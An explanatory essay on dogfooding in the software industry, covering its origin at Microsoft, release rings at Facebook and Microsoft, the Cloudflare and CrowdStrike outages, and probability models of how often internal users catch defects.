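# Dogfooding in the software industry: what internal use catches, what it misses, and what follows for AI labs

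## What dogfooding is and where the practice came from

Dogfooding means that a company uses its own product for real work, usually before customers get it. The word is short for "eating your own dog food", a phrase that spread from Microsoft through the software industry in the 1990s. A company that makes an email program dogfoods it by moving its staff's mail onto the unfinished version and keeping it there. An accountant chasing an invoice then has to use the new program, and can't email the customer until it works.

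People in the industry disagree about what counts as dogfooding. Raymond Chen (2011) wrote in *Microspeak* that purists at Microsoft kept the word for a product group using its own product, while most of the company applied it to any pre-release product in everyday use. Chen's Windows division ran its mail on an unfinished version of Exchange, the company's mail server, which ran on an unfinished version of Windows. Members of the American Dialect Society's mailing list had a similar disagreement in a thread that includes early examples of the word from O'Toole (2011), in *dogfooding*. One member thought the word applied only to software that its developers could use to build its next version, which would include Windows but exclude a program for calculating the stresses in a bridge. Another, Dave Wilton, answered that a database company dogfoods when its sales and accounting departments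 run on the database, and that a product already on sale counts too. Wilton's broader sense is more useful for studying defects, because accountants do things with software that its programmers do not.

Suppose the email program drops the attachment whenever somebody forwards a message while offline. The fault in the code is a defect, and each dropped attachment is a failure. The defect is there from the day a programmer writes it, but it does no harm until somebody forwards an attachment offline. ASTQB's *Fundamentals of Testing*, a syllabus for professional testers, makes the same distinction: running the software triggers failures, and debugging is the separate job of tracing them back to the defects that cause them. Users encounter only the failures, so an office where everyone sits on a wired network can use the program for months and have nothing to report.

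That office has a particular usage profile, meaning what a group of people does with a product, how often, and on what equipment and settings. The idea comes from reliability engineering, where Musa (1993), in *Operational profiles in software-reliability engineering*, proposed that developers describe quantitatively how people will use a system and then divide their effort among its functions according to use. A sales force that works mostly on trains has a different profile from the wired office and will run into the attachment defect in its first week.

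A build is one compiled or configured version of a product. A team may produce one every day. Hardcore Software's *012. I Shipped, Therefore I Am* recounts that the developers of Windows NT, Microsoft's operating system for business, did their own work on daily builds. Alpha and beta are pre-release versions. The alpha comes first and is often internal, while the beta usually goes to outside volunteers. Testers' glossaries are stricter about who takes part. ASTQB's *Glossary of Software Testing Terms v3* defines alpha testing as taking place at the developers' site but with people from outside the development organization, and SLSTB's *Foundation Terms* places beta testing at an external site. Working programmers use the terms more loosely. Wilton thought most alphas were too broken to depend on, though a late one might do.

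A release ring is a group of users who receive a new build before the next, larger group does. For the email program, the rings might be the team that writes it, then the whole company, then outside volunteers, then everyone. Dogfooding happens in the first two rings, which contain only employees.

### How it differs from other ways of trying out a product

In planned testing, somebody decides beforehand which functions to test and what a correct result looks like. This can miss problems that come up in actual use. Joel Spolsky, co-founder of Fog Creek Software, gives an example in *What is the Work of Dogs in this Country?* (2001), a post on his blog Joel on Software. Fog Creek's testers had gone through CityDesk, a program for building websites, by pulling down every menu and checking that it worked. Spolsky believed the product was about three weeks from shipping. He took a build home,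 tried to make a simple site, and immediately hit bugs that stopped him from continuing. By the end of one Sunday afternoon, after what he estimated was no more than two hours' work, he had a list of 45 problems.

The count is Spolsky's alone, and he conceded that many of the 45 problems were inconveniences rather than defects. The showstoppers are harder to dismiss. A menu-by-menu check tests each function alone, but building a site requires several functions to work in sequence on the same material, and nobody had tried that with CityDesk.

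Testers also struggle to imitate scale. The engineers who ran Microsoft's public website, then the fifth largest presence on the web, put pre-release server software on the live site. Microsoft said that product teams could never create such conditions in an isolated laboratory.

In a usability study, developers watch an outsider attempt a task instead of using the product themselves, as they do in dogfooding. Spolsky's readers took his enthusiasm for dogfooding as hostility to usability studies. An analyst at the research firm Giga called dogfooding "one of the most pernicious barriers to doing true usability", and Spolsky replied, on Joel on Software (2001), that he recommended both and saw no conflict. The two methods are compatible, but the analyst had a point, since a team that uses its own product all day may easily conclude that it knows what using the product is like. In an anecdote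 Spolsky relayed the same month, some newcomers to online shopping were asked for a username and password and typed in the ones for their AOL internet accounts, assuming that the AOL password worked everywhere. The people who built the checkout page would not have made that mistake, so they would not have discovered the problem by shopping there themselves.

Outside beta tests bring in strangers with their own computers and habits, but those volunteers don't have to keep using the product. A volunteer who finds the beta of an email program annoying can go back to the old one and never mention it, while an employee whose mail has moved to the new program cannot, or at least not without asking. *What is Dogfood?*, by a Microsoft engineer who signs as Kahren, defines the practice as "using & relying on" the company's products in day-to-day jobs, and relying on them is what distinguishes dogfooding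 from beta testing. Staff depend on the product for work they would have to do anyway, so they try combinations of actions that no one thought to list, and failures disrupt their work.

Dogfooding can seriously disrupt a company's own work. A former Microsoft employee recalled on AlleyWatch that midway through work on the 2007 versions of Outlook and Exchange, the company's internal test mail system would go down for days at a time. Staff sent important messages by instant messenger and through the bug-reporting system. Some executives on the stable mail system heard about the outages and asked to be moved to the test system, partly to see the problems for themselves and partly to add pressure.

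### The origin at Microsoft, and an earlier case at Apple

The name "dogfooding" goes back to the late 1980s, when Microsoft was doing badly in network software, which lets office computers share files and printers. Paul Maritz, who ran Microsoft's product, LAN Manager, recalled that its competitor Novell had 80 per cent of the market. He said in an interview for *Microsoft@50*, a podcast series from From Startup to Exit, that he had emailed his group to say they had no customers, so they would have to be their own beta testers and eat their own dog food. Brian Valentine, a colleague, then set up a test server named `\\dogfood`, and the word caught on.

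LAN Manager's team had no customers to ask, and nobody in this story argued that employees made better testers than customers did. The product's later history doesn't show that the practice worked. GeekWire, reporting on the podcast, gave dogfooding part of the credit for Microsoft's eventual victory over Novell. But when the podcast's hosts asked Maritz what lay behind that victory, he named Windows NT. He said it let a single server handle files, printing and email, which left little reason to buy a separate one from Novell.

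Most of the story comes from people's memories. Caplan-Bricker (2013), writing in *The New Republic*, dated the email to 1988 and quoted a sentence about having to "eat our own dogfood and test the product ourselves", without giving a source. She has Maritz writing to one colleague, whereas he recalled writing to the group. *Inside Out* (2000), the book writers usually cite for the email, also draws on recollections, since Microsoft compiled it for its twenty-fifth anniversary from interviews with current and former employees. The accounts agree on the main point, that a manager short of customers told his team to use the product themselves, and there is no particular reason to doubt it.

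The dog food image is older than the email. Maritz credits it to Jim Harris, Microsoft's first head of sales to computer makers, who used to lean back after a presentation and ask, "Yes, but will the dogs eat the dog food?" Harris's dogs were the customers, and Maritz's email replaced them with Microsoft's own staff. Accounts of where Harris found the phrase are guesses. GeekWire repeats a belief, which it traces to the former Windows executive Steven Sinofsky, that it came from television advertisements for Alpo in which the actor Lorne Greene said he fed the product to his own dogs. Harrison (2006), in *Eating Your Own Dog Food*, an editorial in *IEEE Software*, also tells the Alpo story, along with another he had heard, in which the president of Kal Kan Pet Food ate a can of dog food at each annual shareholders' meeting. Caplan-Bricker treats the Alpo connection as legend, which seems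 right. The verb appeared in writing later, from 1996 according to the A.Word.A.Day entry for *dogfood*.

Microsoft adopted the practice unevenly. Sinofsky recalls in Hardcore Software's *021. Expanding Breadth versus Coherency* that early in the project that became Exchange, the company's own email still ran on Xenix, its version of the Unix operating system, rather than on the mail product it sold.

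Apple had acted on the same idea in 1980, before it had this name, as a memo from the time shows. On 1 February, the company's president, Mike Scott, sent it to "Purchasing and Everyone" under the heading "YOU ALL BETTER READ THIS". Scott (1980), in *No More Typewriters*, immediately banned the purchase or lease of typewriters and set a goal of having none in the building by 1 January 1981. "Let's prove it inside before we try and convince our customers," he wrote. He also wanted a word processor made by DEC, another computer company, gone as soon as possible. Staff who gave up a typewriter for an Apple II running the Apple Writer program would be first in line for the company's new high-performance machines.

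Scott's memo shares a defining feature of dogfooding, compulsory use, because Apple's secretaries had to type their letters in Apple Writer whatever they thought of it. But the memo includes no request to report problems. Scott wanted to show that the typewriter was obsolete, not to find faults in the software.

### Three purposes

Scott's aim differs from that of a team hunting bugs, and a third aim has developed alongside them. Companies tend to mix the three. Kahren's reasons for dogfooding at Microsoft include finding problems that test environments had missed, encountering the same design flaws as customers, and showing customers that "we believe in our products".

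Chen says the purpose of dogfooding is to find defects. When a fault in unfinished Windows brings down unfinished Exchange, he wrote, the Windows division cannot send email while somebody investigates, and it puts up with this so that customers won't have to. Internal use can also speed up repairs. Debugging starts with reproducing the failure, which is much easier when the person it happened to works down the hall than when a stranger reports it. Spolsky wrote his blog in a development version of CityDesk running inside a debugger, a tool for inspecting a program as it runs. If it crashed during a long unsaved essay, he had to fix the bug on the spot or lose the essay.

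A second purpose of dogfooding is to make developers feel their users' problems. In Joel on Software's *News* (2004), Spolsky claimed that a developer who is also a user acquires "user empathy" automatically. His best evidence was a contrasting case, the email company Juno, where he had once worked and where about 175 employees used Microsoft Outlook for their own mail. Juno's president insisted on showing customers pop-up advertisements at six different points, until he got all six himself at home and thought two might be enough. Lack of empathy was only part of the problem, though, because by Spolsky's account management would not let the staff fix the program.

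The delivery company DoorDash has a mandatory programme for this second purpose. *Your next DoorDash delivery could be brought to you by its billionaire* (Durbin and Chea, 2023) reports that thousands of salaried employees must make at least four deliveries a year. The stated aim is for staff to understand what drivers go through, but the programme also turns up bugs. Andy Fang, the chief technology officer, found that the app had sent him to the wrong address for a restaurant. It had earlier set his shift three hours off because it assumed he was still on the East Coast. Fang admits that making deliveries gives him only a limited understanding of drivers' experience. He made $15.50 in 51 minutes on the afternoon the article describes, while his pay package for 2022 was $2.79 million. He also takes advice from a council of drivers. DoorDash engineers would not otherwise have to make deliveries,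 so the programme is at best a borderline case of dogfooding.

The last purpose is to show customers that a company trusts its own product. In a 2002 message that O'Toole found, a marketing manager at Computer Associates told a customer's adviser that the client could rely on the company's Ingres database because the company built its own new projects on it ("we drink our own champagne!"). Caplan-Bricker judged that by 2013 dogfooding was as much about appearances as about removing flaws, and reporters noticed when Google's Eric Schmidt carried a BlackBerry instead of a phone running Google's Android.

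A company can succeed at one of these purposes and fail at the others. An executive who carries the finished phone in public reassures customers but finds almost no defects. A team that has a month of problems with its own mail server may find many bugs without learning what a first-time user would think of the program. The following sections judge dogfooding only by the first purpose, which is to find defects early enough to fix them before customers encounter them.

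## How an internal release works, from build to launch decision

An employee's bug report is most useful while the company can still hold the product back, so large software companies build dogfooding into their release schedules. Facebook had a strong reason to do this for its phone apps, because a bad release is harder to undo on a phone than on a website. A website's owner can quickly return every visitor to the previous version, but a phone app goes out as one large file through Apple's or Google's store, and users install updates when they like, if at all. *Continuous Deployment of Mobile Software at Facebook* (Rossi, Shibley and colleagues, 2016) describes how the company handled this when more than a billion people used its mobile software every day.

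### Facebook's two-week cycle

When an engineer changed how the iPhone app loaded photos, a colleague first reviewed the change. Automated tests then ran, and if they passed, the change went into the master branch, the copy of the code that all developers shared. Every second Sunday at 6 p.m., the release engineering team copied the master branch to create a release branch, which they then stabilized for public release. Meanwhile, developers kept adding to the master branch for the next release.

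Facebook then spent five days stabilizing the release. Three times a day, it built the app from the release branch and offered the new build to its staff. To fix a bug they found, such as photos coming up blank, an engineer had to put the fix into the master branch, then ask the release engineers to copy it to the release branch and justify the request. The release engineers called this cherry-picking. They could refuse, and probably would if the fix depended on more than about five other changes or altered something as basic as networking. They accepted cosmetic improvements only in the first two or three days. Any fix can introduce a new defect, and the later the fix arrives, the less time staff have to find it.

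Then the team froze the code and let it soak for three days, accepting only fixes for defects serious enough to stop the release. Slow faults, such as a gradual loss of free memory, are more likely to appear during a soak because they have little time to develop in a build that changes every few hours. On the second Monday after creating the branch, Facebook sent the app to Apple for review, and it reached the public later that week.

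Facebook kept the release date fixed and changed what went into the release. Release engineers could remove a troublesome change by restoring the older code. If the release still looked unsafe, they cancelled it and moved everything to the next one. This had happened once in the previous nine months. When developers pushed a larger share of their changes on the day of the cut, the release needed more cherry-picks afterwards, probably because people had rushed to meet the deadline. Facebook moved the cut from Thursday to Sunday, when fewer people push code, and the releases cut on Sundays needed fewer cherry-picks.

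The Android version followed the same steps in one week, with a freeze on Thursday and release from the next Monday. It also had outside testers, with a daily alpha going to tens of thousands of people and a daily beta to about 3 million. Facebook built the beta from the release branch but the alpha straight from the master branch, so some outsiders could run into a defect before any employee did. The company relied on these volunteers more heavily for Android partly because its own staff preferred iPhones. On release, the new version went to 20 per cent of Android users, then 50, then everyone over three days, and engineers checked its stability after each increase. Releasing in stages limited how many customers a defect could harm, but the first 20 per cent, who were far more numerous than the beta testers, were still exposed to any defect that testing had missed.

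### Shorter and longer rings

Facebook releases changes to its website much faster. Until 2016 it updated the site three times a day from a weekly release branch, but by then engineers were adding more than 1,000 changes a day, and preparing a weekly release of up to 10,000 took too much manual work. Since April 2017, according to Facebook, a batch of tens or hundreds of changes has gone out every few hours. Employees get each batch first. If no alarm goes off, the batch goes to 2 per cent of the site's production servers and then to all of them. Anyone who sees a batch going wrong can halt it with an emergency stop button. Facebook also introduced the new system itself in rings, starting with half its employees, followed by 0.1 per cent of its web traffic.

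Staff therefore have at most a few hours to use a change to the website before the public gets it, compared with eight days for an iPhone release. A website defect that appears only at the end of a working week will reach the public before staff notice it. Facebook can tolerate this because it can quickly undo a change to its own servers. It also puts many new features behind a switch called Gatekeeper, which turns a feature on or off without a new release. This makes repairs easier but complicates dogfooding, because staff can use a build for days without testing a feature that is off.

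The first ring can also be customers instead of employees. *Continuous Deployment at Facebook and OANDA*, by Savor, Douglas and colleagues, describes how OANDA, a currency-trading firm, runs new software on a demonstration system before it reaches the system that handles real money. Real clients use the demonstration system to trade with virtual money. It has far more clients than the real system, and a failure there doesn't cost them any money.

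Microsoft has used more rings for Windows, and in 2015 it let release dates move rather than change what a release contained. Each build of Windows 10 went first to the Canary ring, which GamesBeat's *How Microsoft built, and is still building, Windows 10* describes as daily updates for Windows developers only. A build had to meet set criteria each time it advanced, first to the wider operating systems group, then to the rest of Microsoft, and finally to outside volunteers called Insiders, who chose a Fast or a Slow ring. Microsoft's *Frequency and predictability of builds for Windows Insiders* (2015) estimates that the Canary ring received two to three times as many builds as the next ring, because developers caught problems there. On that estimate, between half and two-thirds of builds never left the Canary ring.

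When Insiders complained that Microsoft would not tell them when to expect the next build, Microsoft answered that promising a date would delay builds and make them more out of date. To be sure of meeting the date, engineers would choose one well in the future, stop adding features early, and hold back a good build if they finished early. Without a date, a build from one Friday could run on thousands of employees' machines and reach Insiders about a week later.

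Microsoft's information technology department runs a separate set of rings to install Windows across the company. *Deployment rings make sequencing Windows updates fast and simple*, an account Microsoft has since archived, describes a rollout that starts with a small team on daily builds, expands to about 1,000 volunteers, and then reaches some 200,000 devices in waves of 30,000 or more. The department did not update sales and finance machines near the end of the financial year, and it held back updates for device models with known driver faults. These precautions were sensible for a business, but they meant that finance staff were not trying new software in the weeks when they used Windows most heavily.

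In 2026 Microsoft changed how its outside rings, which it now calls channels, handle unfinished features. It had been switching on new features for only some of the volunteers who installed a given build, so people read about a feature, updated their computers and could not find it. *Improving your Windows Insider experience* (2026) calls this the biggest frustration the company hears about. Volunteers in the Beta channel now get every feature that Microsoft announces for their build. Those in the earlier-stage Experimental channel, which replaced two older channels, can turn particular features on or off. Microsoft began moving people over on 24 April, according to *We're moving to Experimental and Beta* (2026). The change should help find defects as well as improve morale, since volunteers can't report a fault in a feature they don't have. But volunteers who pick their own features are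 likely to pick the ones that interest them, so the dull ones may get less use.

### Telemetry and human reports

A ring is of little use unless its failures reach someone who can fix them, and at Facebook they did so in two ways. The first was telemetry, the data that software sends back automatically. Whenever a Facebook app crashed, it sent a report without the employee having to write one, and bots sorted the reports into crashes, freezes and lesser errors. If the rate for some kind of crash passed a set threshold, a bot filed it as a launch-blocking issue. Another program compared the code running at the time of the crash with recent changes, and alerted the developer whose change was the closest match.

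Crash reports miss bugs that do not crash the app, such as posting a photograph to the wrong album. Facebook relied on users to report these, which they could do by shaking the phone to open a "Report a Problem" form. The reports went into a database called Flytrap. Each employee's report automatically became a task in the system that engineers used to manage the release, while a customer's report became one only if a bot found that enough other people had reported the same thing.

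Customer reports were filtered because they included trivial complaints, feature requests and, in the words of Rossi and colleagues, "sometimes just junk". If one in 100,000 of a billion daily users sent a report, there would be 10,000 reports a day, far too many to hand to engineers one by one. Employees are fewer and easier to question. The filter was reasonable, but it gave an employee's report more weight than a customer's. If a defect affected only a rare model of phone, one employee with that phone could get it onto the list, while a few dozen customers might never reach the threshold.

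Someone then has to decide whether the product is fit to release. At Facebook, a release engineering team of fewer than ten people made this decision with senior developers on loan for one release at a time. Bots could nominate launch-blocking issues, but the final decision was a judgement call, and the team thought it had become stricter over the years. Microsoft relies on much more data. A page from the database company Citus Data describes a "ship-room" team that examines 20,000 diagnostic measures, along with comments from engineers who use the pre-release version, before a Windows update goes out. Microsoft's *Data, insights and listening to improve the customer experience* (2019) adds that the company considers a wider release only once internal results show stable and improving quality.

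Cloudflare, whose network carries traffic between websites and their visitors, has automated much of the launch decision. Under the system described in *Code Orange* (2025), each team must specify in advance which measurements would count as failure, how fast the software should spread and what to do if it fails. New software handles employees' traffic first, then that of customers on free plans, then everyone else's. If the measurements indicate failure at any stage, the system automatically restores the old version. This is much faster than meeting to decide, but it works only for the kinds of failure that somebody thought to measure.

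### Changes that skip the internal ring

Cloudflare had such a staged process for its software in 2019, but on 2 July that year a change that had not gone through the stages took much of its network offline. New software normally went first to a site called DOG, which served only Cloudflare's employees, then to one called PIG (for guinea pig), which served a few non-paying customers, and then to three "canary" sites with a broader mix of customers. This could take hours or days. The change on 2 July was a new rule for the firewall that Cloudflare sold to block attacks on customers' websites. Cloudflare sent such rules straight to its servers worldwide, usually in under three seconds, to protect customers before attackers could exploit a newly published weakness.

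The rule was a minor, non-urgent improvement. It contained a regular expression, a pattern for searching text, that made the software try a huge number of possible matches. *Details of the Cloudflare outage on July 2, 2019* (Graham-Cumming, 2019) illustrates the problem with a simplified version of the pattern, which takes 23 steps to match `x=x` and 555 steps when there are twenty x's after the equals sign. An engineer released the rule at 13:42 UTC, and the first alarm went off three minutes later. Processors across the network were running at full capacity, and traffic fell by about 80 per cent. The outage lasted 27 minutes.

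Cloudflare had tested the rule beforehand to check that the firewall blocked the right requests and let the others through, but the tests did not measure processor use. Weeks earlier, an engineer had accidentally removed a safeguard against patterns that use too much processor time. Engineers had set the rule to watch traffic without blocking anything, which still required running it. An hour at DOG would very probably have exposed the problem, because the rule overwhelmed machines in cities around the world within minutes of being applied to ordinary traffic.

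Afterwards Cloudflare restored the safeguard, inspected all 3,868 of its managed rules by hand, and set out to replace the software that matched the patterns. It also decided to release firewall rules in stages, like other software, but kept the option of releasing them worldwide immediately during an active attack.

The security company CrowdStrike made a similar exception, with much worse results. Its main product is a sensor that runs deep inside a customer's computer and watches for signs of attack. According to CrowdStrike's *Preliminary Post Incident Review (PIR)* (2024), each new version of the sensor went to the company's own staff first, then to early adopters, then to everyone, and cautious customers could stay one or two versions behind. The sensor also used files describing suspicious behaviour, which CrowdStrike called Rapid Response Content. Those files went to customers after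 automatic checks, without going to staff first, and customers could not delay them. At 04:09 UTC on 19 July 2024, CrowdStrike released a file that crashed Windows. Cybersecurity Dive put the number of affected computers at about 8.5 million. CrowdStrike withdrew the file after 78 minutes, but that did not fix the computers that had already crashed, and it took until 29 July for about 99 per cent of its Windows sensors to be back online.

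The faulty code had been through dogfooding. CrowdStrike's *External Technical Root Cause Analysis* (2024) traces the crash to a mismatch in a sensor version from February. One part of the system expected 21 pieces of information about an event, but the sensor supplied only 20. This did no harm for months, because every test and every earlier file had a wildcard in the twenty-first position, which accepts any value, so the sensor never tried to read that item. The July file was the first to require a specific value there. The sensor then tried to read a twenty-first item that did not exist, which crashed Windows.

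CrowdStrike's staff could have run the February sensor indefinitely without a crash, because the defect caused one only with a file that did not exist until July. Their use tested the sensor only with the files available at the time, and nobody had tried it with the new one. With the July file installed, a machine crashed the next time Windows notified the sensor of a certain kind of communication between programs, so running the file on even a few staff machines would very likely have revealed the defect.

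CrowdStrike corrected the count, made the sensor check the list's length before reading from it, and changed its tests to try specific values in every position. It also began releasing content through successive rings, pausing at each to gather telemetry. By the following summer, according to CrowdStrike's *One Year Later* (2025), customers could set different schedules for test machines and critical ones, or hold their systems on a particular version of the content. Customers who delay new content have more time to spot a bad file but get new protections later.

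Cloudflare's remedy was too narrow. In 2019 it promised to release firewall rules in stages, but other configuration changes, meaning new settings for existing software, still went everywhere within seconds. Two of these changes caused outages in 2025. On 18 November, an automatic update to the system that identifies bots brought down Cloudflare's network for about two hours and ten minutes. On 5 December, staff changed a security tool while hurrying to protect customers from a newly found weakness in React, a popular programming framework, and Cloudflare stopped serving 28 per cent of the applications behind it for about 25 minutes. Cloudflare acknowledged that it had never applied its staged method to configuration.

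The exception has a reasonable basis, because a process that takes days would leave customers exposed to attacks. In the two months before the 2019 outage, Cloudflare handled 476 requests to change firewall rules, about one every three hours, and some of those changes had to go out before attackers could act. But the 2019 rule was routine, and Cloudflare wrote after the 2025 failures that near-instant worldwide changes are rarely necessary. Running most changes briefly on an employees-only site first would do little harm. The follow-up to Cloudflare's *Code Orange* reports that by spring 2026 the company had built Snapstone, a system that packages settings and releases them gradually, with automatic reversal. It covers most, but not all, internal configuration changes.

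### When the repair depends on the broken product

In Raymond Chen's account, Windows engineers who lost their email to an unfinished build could still talk to each other in person. A failure does more harm when engineers need the failed product to reach the tools for fixing it. During the 2019 outage, Cloudflare's engineers agreed at 14:02 to shut off the firewall worldwide, then found that they could not log in to do it. They used Cloudflare's own Access product to reach their internal control panel, and Access was down too. They also could not reach the build system or the tracker for engineering work. A workaround existed, but few people had practised it, and some had lost their credentials because they seldom used the control panel. Graham-Cumming records that a team member finally shut off the firewall at 14:07, so the lockout took up five of the outage's 27 minutes.

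Facebook's outage on 4 October 2021 took longer to fix. During routine maintenance, a command meant to assess spare capacity disconnected all the company's data centres from one another. A checking tool should have stopped the command but had a bug. Facebook's domain name servers, which tell the rest of the internet where to find its sites, could no longer reach the data centres and so made themselves unreachable, as designed. Facebook (2021) explained that this also broke many of the internal tools its engineers would have used to investigate. Their emergency network connection was down too, so the company had to send people to the data centres, where strict physical security slowed them down.

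The outage shows a risk that a company takes when it runs its work on its own systems, which is that one fault can stop both the service and the people trying to restore it. It was not a failure of dogfooding in the narrow sense, because the network was infrastructure rather than an unfinished product that staff were testing, and the maintenance command did not pass through an internal ring before it reached the live network. Facebook had rehearsed losing a whole region, which helped it restore services without a second round of crashes, but it had never rehearsed losing the entire network.

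It is sensible to exempt emergency tools from dogfooding. Engineers can use the company's product every day and keep a separate way in for when it fails, provided that they practise using it. Cloudflare listed poor training on its bypass among the causes of its 2019 outage, and in 2025 its security systems and circular dependencies again slowed repairs. It has since built backup access to 18 key services and opened its emergency routes, previously limited to a handful of people, to many more engineers. More than 200 of them took part in a drill on 7 April 2026.

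## The probability that internal users find a defect

Holding a build back so that staff can use it costs a company hours or days, and whether the delay is worthwhile depends on how likely they are to run into the build's defects in that time. Suppose that during the trial each user has the same probability p of meeting a particular defect, that is, of doing whatever makes it cause a failure. Each user then has a probability of 1 − p of avoiding it. If one person's luck has no bearing on anyone else's, the probability that all n users avoid the defect is 1 − p multiplied by itself n times, or (1 − p)ⁿ. The probability that at least one of them meets it is what remains:

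1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

Glerum, Kinshumann and colleagues report in *Debugging in the (Very) Large* that 9,000 Microsoft employees used an early version of Office 2010, so n is 9,000 here. The defect frequencies below and the figure of 100 million customers are illustrative.

| Users who meet the defect | Chance that at least one of 9,000 employees meets it | Customers it would hit, out of 100 million | Average number of customers hit if the company fixes whatever staff meet |
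|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 0.9999 | 100,000 | 12 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 0.59 | 10,000 | 4,070 |
| 1 in 100,000 | 0.086 | 1,000 | 910 |
| 1 in a million | 0.009 | 100 | 99 |

The staff will almost certainly find a defect that affects 1 user in 1,000. Their odds of finding one that affects 1 in 10,000 are only slightly better than even. They will almost certainly miss one that affects 1 in a million, though it would still affect 100 customers.

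The last column multiplies the number of customers by the chance that staff miss the defect. It peaks between the two extremes, because staff nearly always catch the very common defects and the very rare ones harm few people. *Rescaling Reliability Bounds for a New Operational Profile* (Bishop, 2002) derives the general rule for repeated tests of a program, which applies here if each employee counts as one test. With n employees, the worst frequency for a defect is 1 in n + 1. Even then, the chance that it escapes all n of them and hits the next user is below 1/(e × n), where e is about 2.718. With 9,000 employees, this limit comes to about 4,090 of the 100 million customers. The limit applies to a single defect, so for a product with 50 unknown defects it is 50 times as high. It also holds only if the company fixes every defect as soon as somebody encounters it, without making the others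 more frequent.

### When nobody has a failure

Sometimes the whole staff uses a build without a single failure, and a manager has to decide how reassuring that is. One approach is to find the highest failure rate that could plausibly have stayed hidden. Let p now stand for the chance that a user meets any failure at all, and look for the value at which a spotless trial would have only a 5 per cent chance of happening:

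(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking natural logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) = −2.996. When p is small, ln(1 − p) is very close to −p, so p is about 3/n. Statisticians call this the rule of three. In *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (1995), Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues urged surgeons to remember it whenever they read about an operation with no recorded complications. They said it holds for more than 30 patients.

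If 9,000 employees use the software without a failure, the rule gives a 95 per cent upper bound of 1 in 3,000, or about 33,000 of the 100 million customers. The true number may be zero, but the trial cannot rule out tens of thousands. The bound is much higher than Bishop's limit because it covers all defects together and takes the clean result as given, whereas Bishop's calculation allows for the chance that staff would have caught the defect. Lowering the bound to 1 in a million would take 3 million users without a failure, which is roughly the size of Facebook's Android beta and far more people than any software company employs.

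Engineers use similar calculations for equipment that must not fail. *Deriving a frequentist conservative confidence bound for probability of failure per demand* (Bishop and Povyakalo, 2016) cites the computer that shuts down the reactor at Sizewell B, a British nuclear power station. Engineers put it through 5,000 simulated emergencies to support a claim that it would fail no more than once in 1,000 emergencies. The safety standard for such tests requires that they resemble real use, that they are independent of one another, and that somebody detects every failure. Tests of a reactor's protection system come close to meeting these conditions, unlike employees' use of an email program, because engineers can reset the system after each test and know that it should have shut the reactor down.

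### When employees are a poor sample

Independence fails if employees share whatever triggers the defect. Suppose a company's 9,000 employees use 90 standard set-ups, with 100 people on each, and a defect depends entirely on the set-up. If the defect affects 1 set-up in 1,000, the trial has 90 independent chances to find it rather than 9,000, and the probability of finding it is about 0.086 rather than nearly 1. If everyone has the same laptop model, 9,000 people test no more hardware configurations than one person does.

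The formula also requires that staff and customers have the same p, and the error when they don't can be much larger. For example, if the email program's offline attachment defect affects 1 in 1,000 people who work offline, and only 900 employees do, then n is really 900, and the chance of finding the defect falls from near certainty to about 0.59. If no employees work offline, the chance is zero.

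More time helps only if somebody on the staff can encounter the defect. If each person has a probability q of encountering it on a given day, the chance that n people find it within t days is 1 − (1 − q)ⁿᵗ. With 9,000 employees and a q of 1 in 100,000, that chance is about 0.086 after one day and 0.51 after eight days, the length of Facebook's internal cycle for its iPhone app. In practice, the later days probably add less than this, because people tend to repeat their routines.

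Bishop and Povyakalo also calculated how far the rule-of-three bound must rise when testing does not match real use. The multiplier is the largest ratio of any group's share of customers to its share of testers. If people who work offline make up 2 per cent of the staff, or 180 employees, but 20 per cent of the customers, the multiplier is ten, and the bound rises from 1 in 3,000 to 1 in 300, or about 333,000 customers. If no employees work offline, all 20 million customers who do could have the failure even after a clean trial.

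The same calculation shows which testers to add. Doubling the number of employees who work at their desks would not lower the bound, because it depends on the 180 who work offline. Finding another 180 offline workers would halve it. In Bishop and Povyakalo's numerical example, one type of event accounts for only six of 3,000 tests. If that type makes up about 10 per cent of real events, the bound rises about fortyfold. Running 300 more tests of that type, which increases the total by a tenth, reduces the rise to a little over twofold. A company can therefore lower its bound substantially with a few hundred well-chosen volunteers, but only if it knows which customers its staff do not resemble, because otherwise it has no ratio to put into the calculation.

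### From meeting a defect to fixing it

An employee can run into a defect without the company learning of it. In *A Mathematical Model of the Finding of Usability Problems*, Nielsen and Landauer (1993) pointed out that a usability study finds a problem only if a user runs into it and the experimenter realizes that this has happened. In dogfooding, the employee usually has to notice the problem and then decide to report it.

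Let d be the probability that an employee who meets the defect notices something wrong, and r the probability that an employee who notices it reports it. The chance that any one employee meets, notices and reports the defect is p × d × r, so the chance that the company receives at least one report is

1 − (1 − pdr)ⁿ

For the defect that affects 1 user in 1,000, we assume, again for illustration, that half of those who encounter it notice it and a tenth of those who notice it report it. Among 9,000 employees, on average nine encounter the defect, 4.5 notice it, and 0.45 report it. At least one employee almost certainly encounters the defect, but the chance of at least one report is about 0.36.

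The company then has to act on the report. If it fixes half of the reported defects, the chance of a repair before release is half of 0.36, or about 0.18. This calculation assumes that one report is enough to get a decision. If the company waits for two people to report the same defect, as it might with a busy bug tracker, the chance that the defect comes up for a decision falls from 0.36 to about 0.075.

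Increasing r is usually cheaper than hiring people. Raising it from 0.1 to 0.5 increases the chance of a report from 0.36 to 0.89, as much as a fivefold increase in staff would. Telemetry raises r for crashes, although Windows asked users for permission before sending a report. Glerum and colleagues estimated from data on more than 100,000 customers' computers that users of Windows XP sent 40 to 50 per cent of error reports. The estimate was 70 to 80 per cent for its successor, Vista, whose users could agree once to send all future reports. If every crash were detected and 40 per cent of reports were sent, 9,000 people would have about a 0.97 chance of revealing a crash that hits 1 in 1,000. An employer can raise the reporting rate further, since Microsoft's system let administrators make reporting compulsory.

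Such telemetry helps much less with a silent defect, one whose failures produce no crash or other obvious sign. If the email program occasionally files a message in the wrong folder, the employee may assume that the message never came. Both d and r are then likely to be small. Few companies could estimate either reliably, because unnoticed failures do not appear in their records.

### Estimating what remains from the reports

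All these formulas require a value for p, which nobody knows before release, but the number of people who report each defect gives some information about what staff have yet to find. Nielsen and Landauer looked at a test in which 15 users tried an office suite with 145 known problems. Just over half of the problems, 76, affected only one user. Nielsen and Landauer inferred that more users would have found more problems, which seems right, since a list made up largely of problems found only once is probably incomplete.

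The Good–Turing estimate of the probability that the next report will concern a defect nobody has reported before is s/m, where s is the number of defects with exactly one report and m is the total number of reports. I. J. Good published it in 1953 and credited it to Alan Turing. If staff file 200 reports, and eight defects have exactly one report each, the estimate is 4 per cent.

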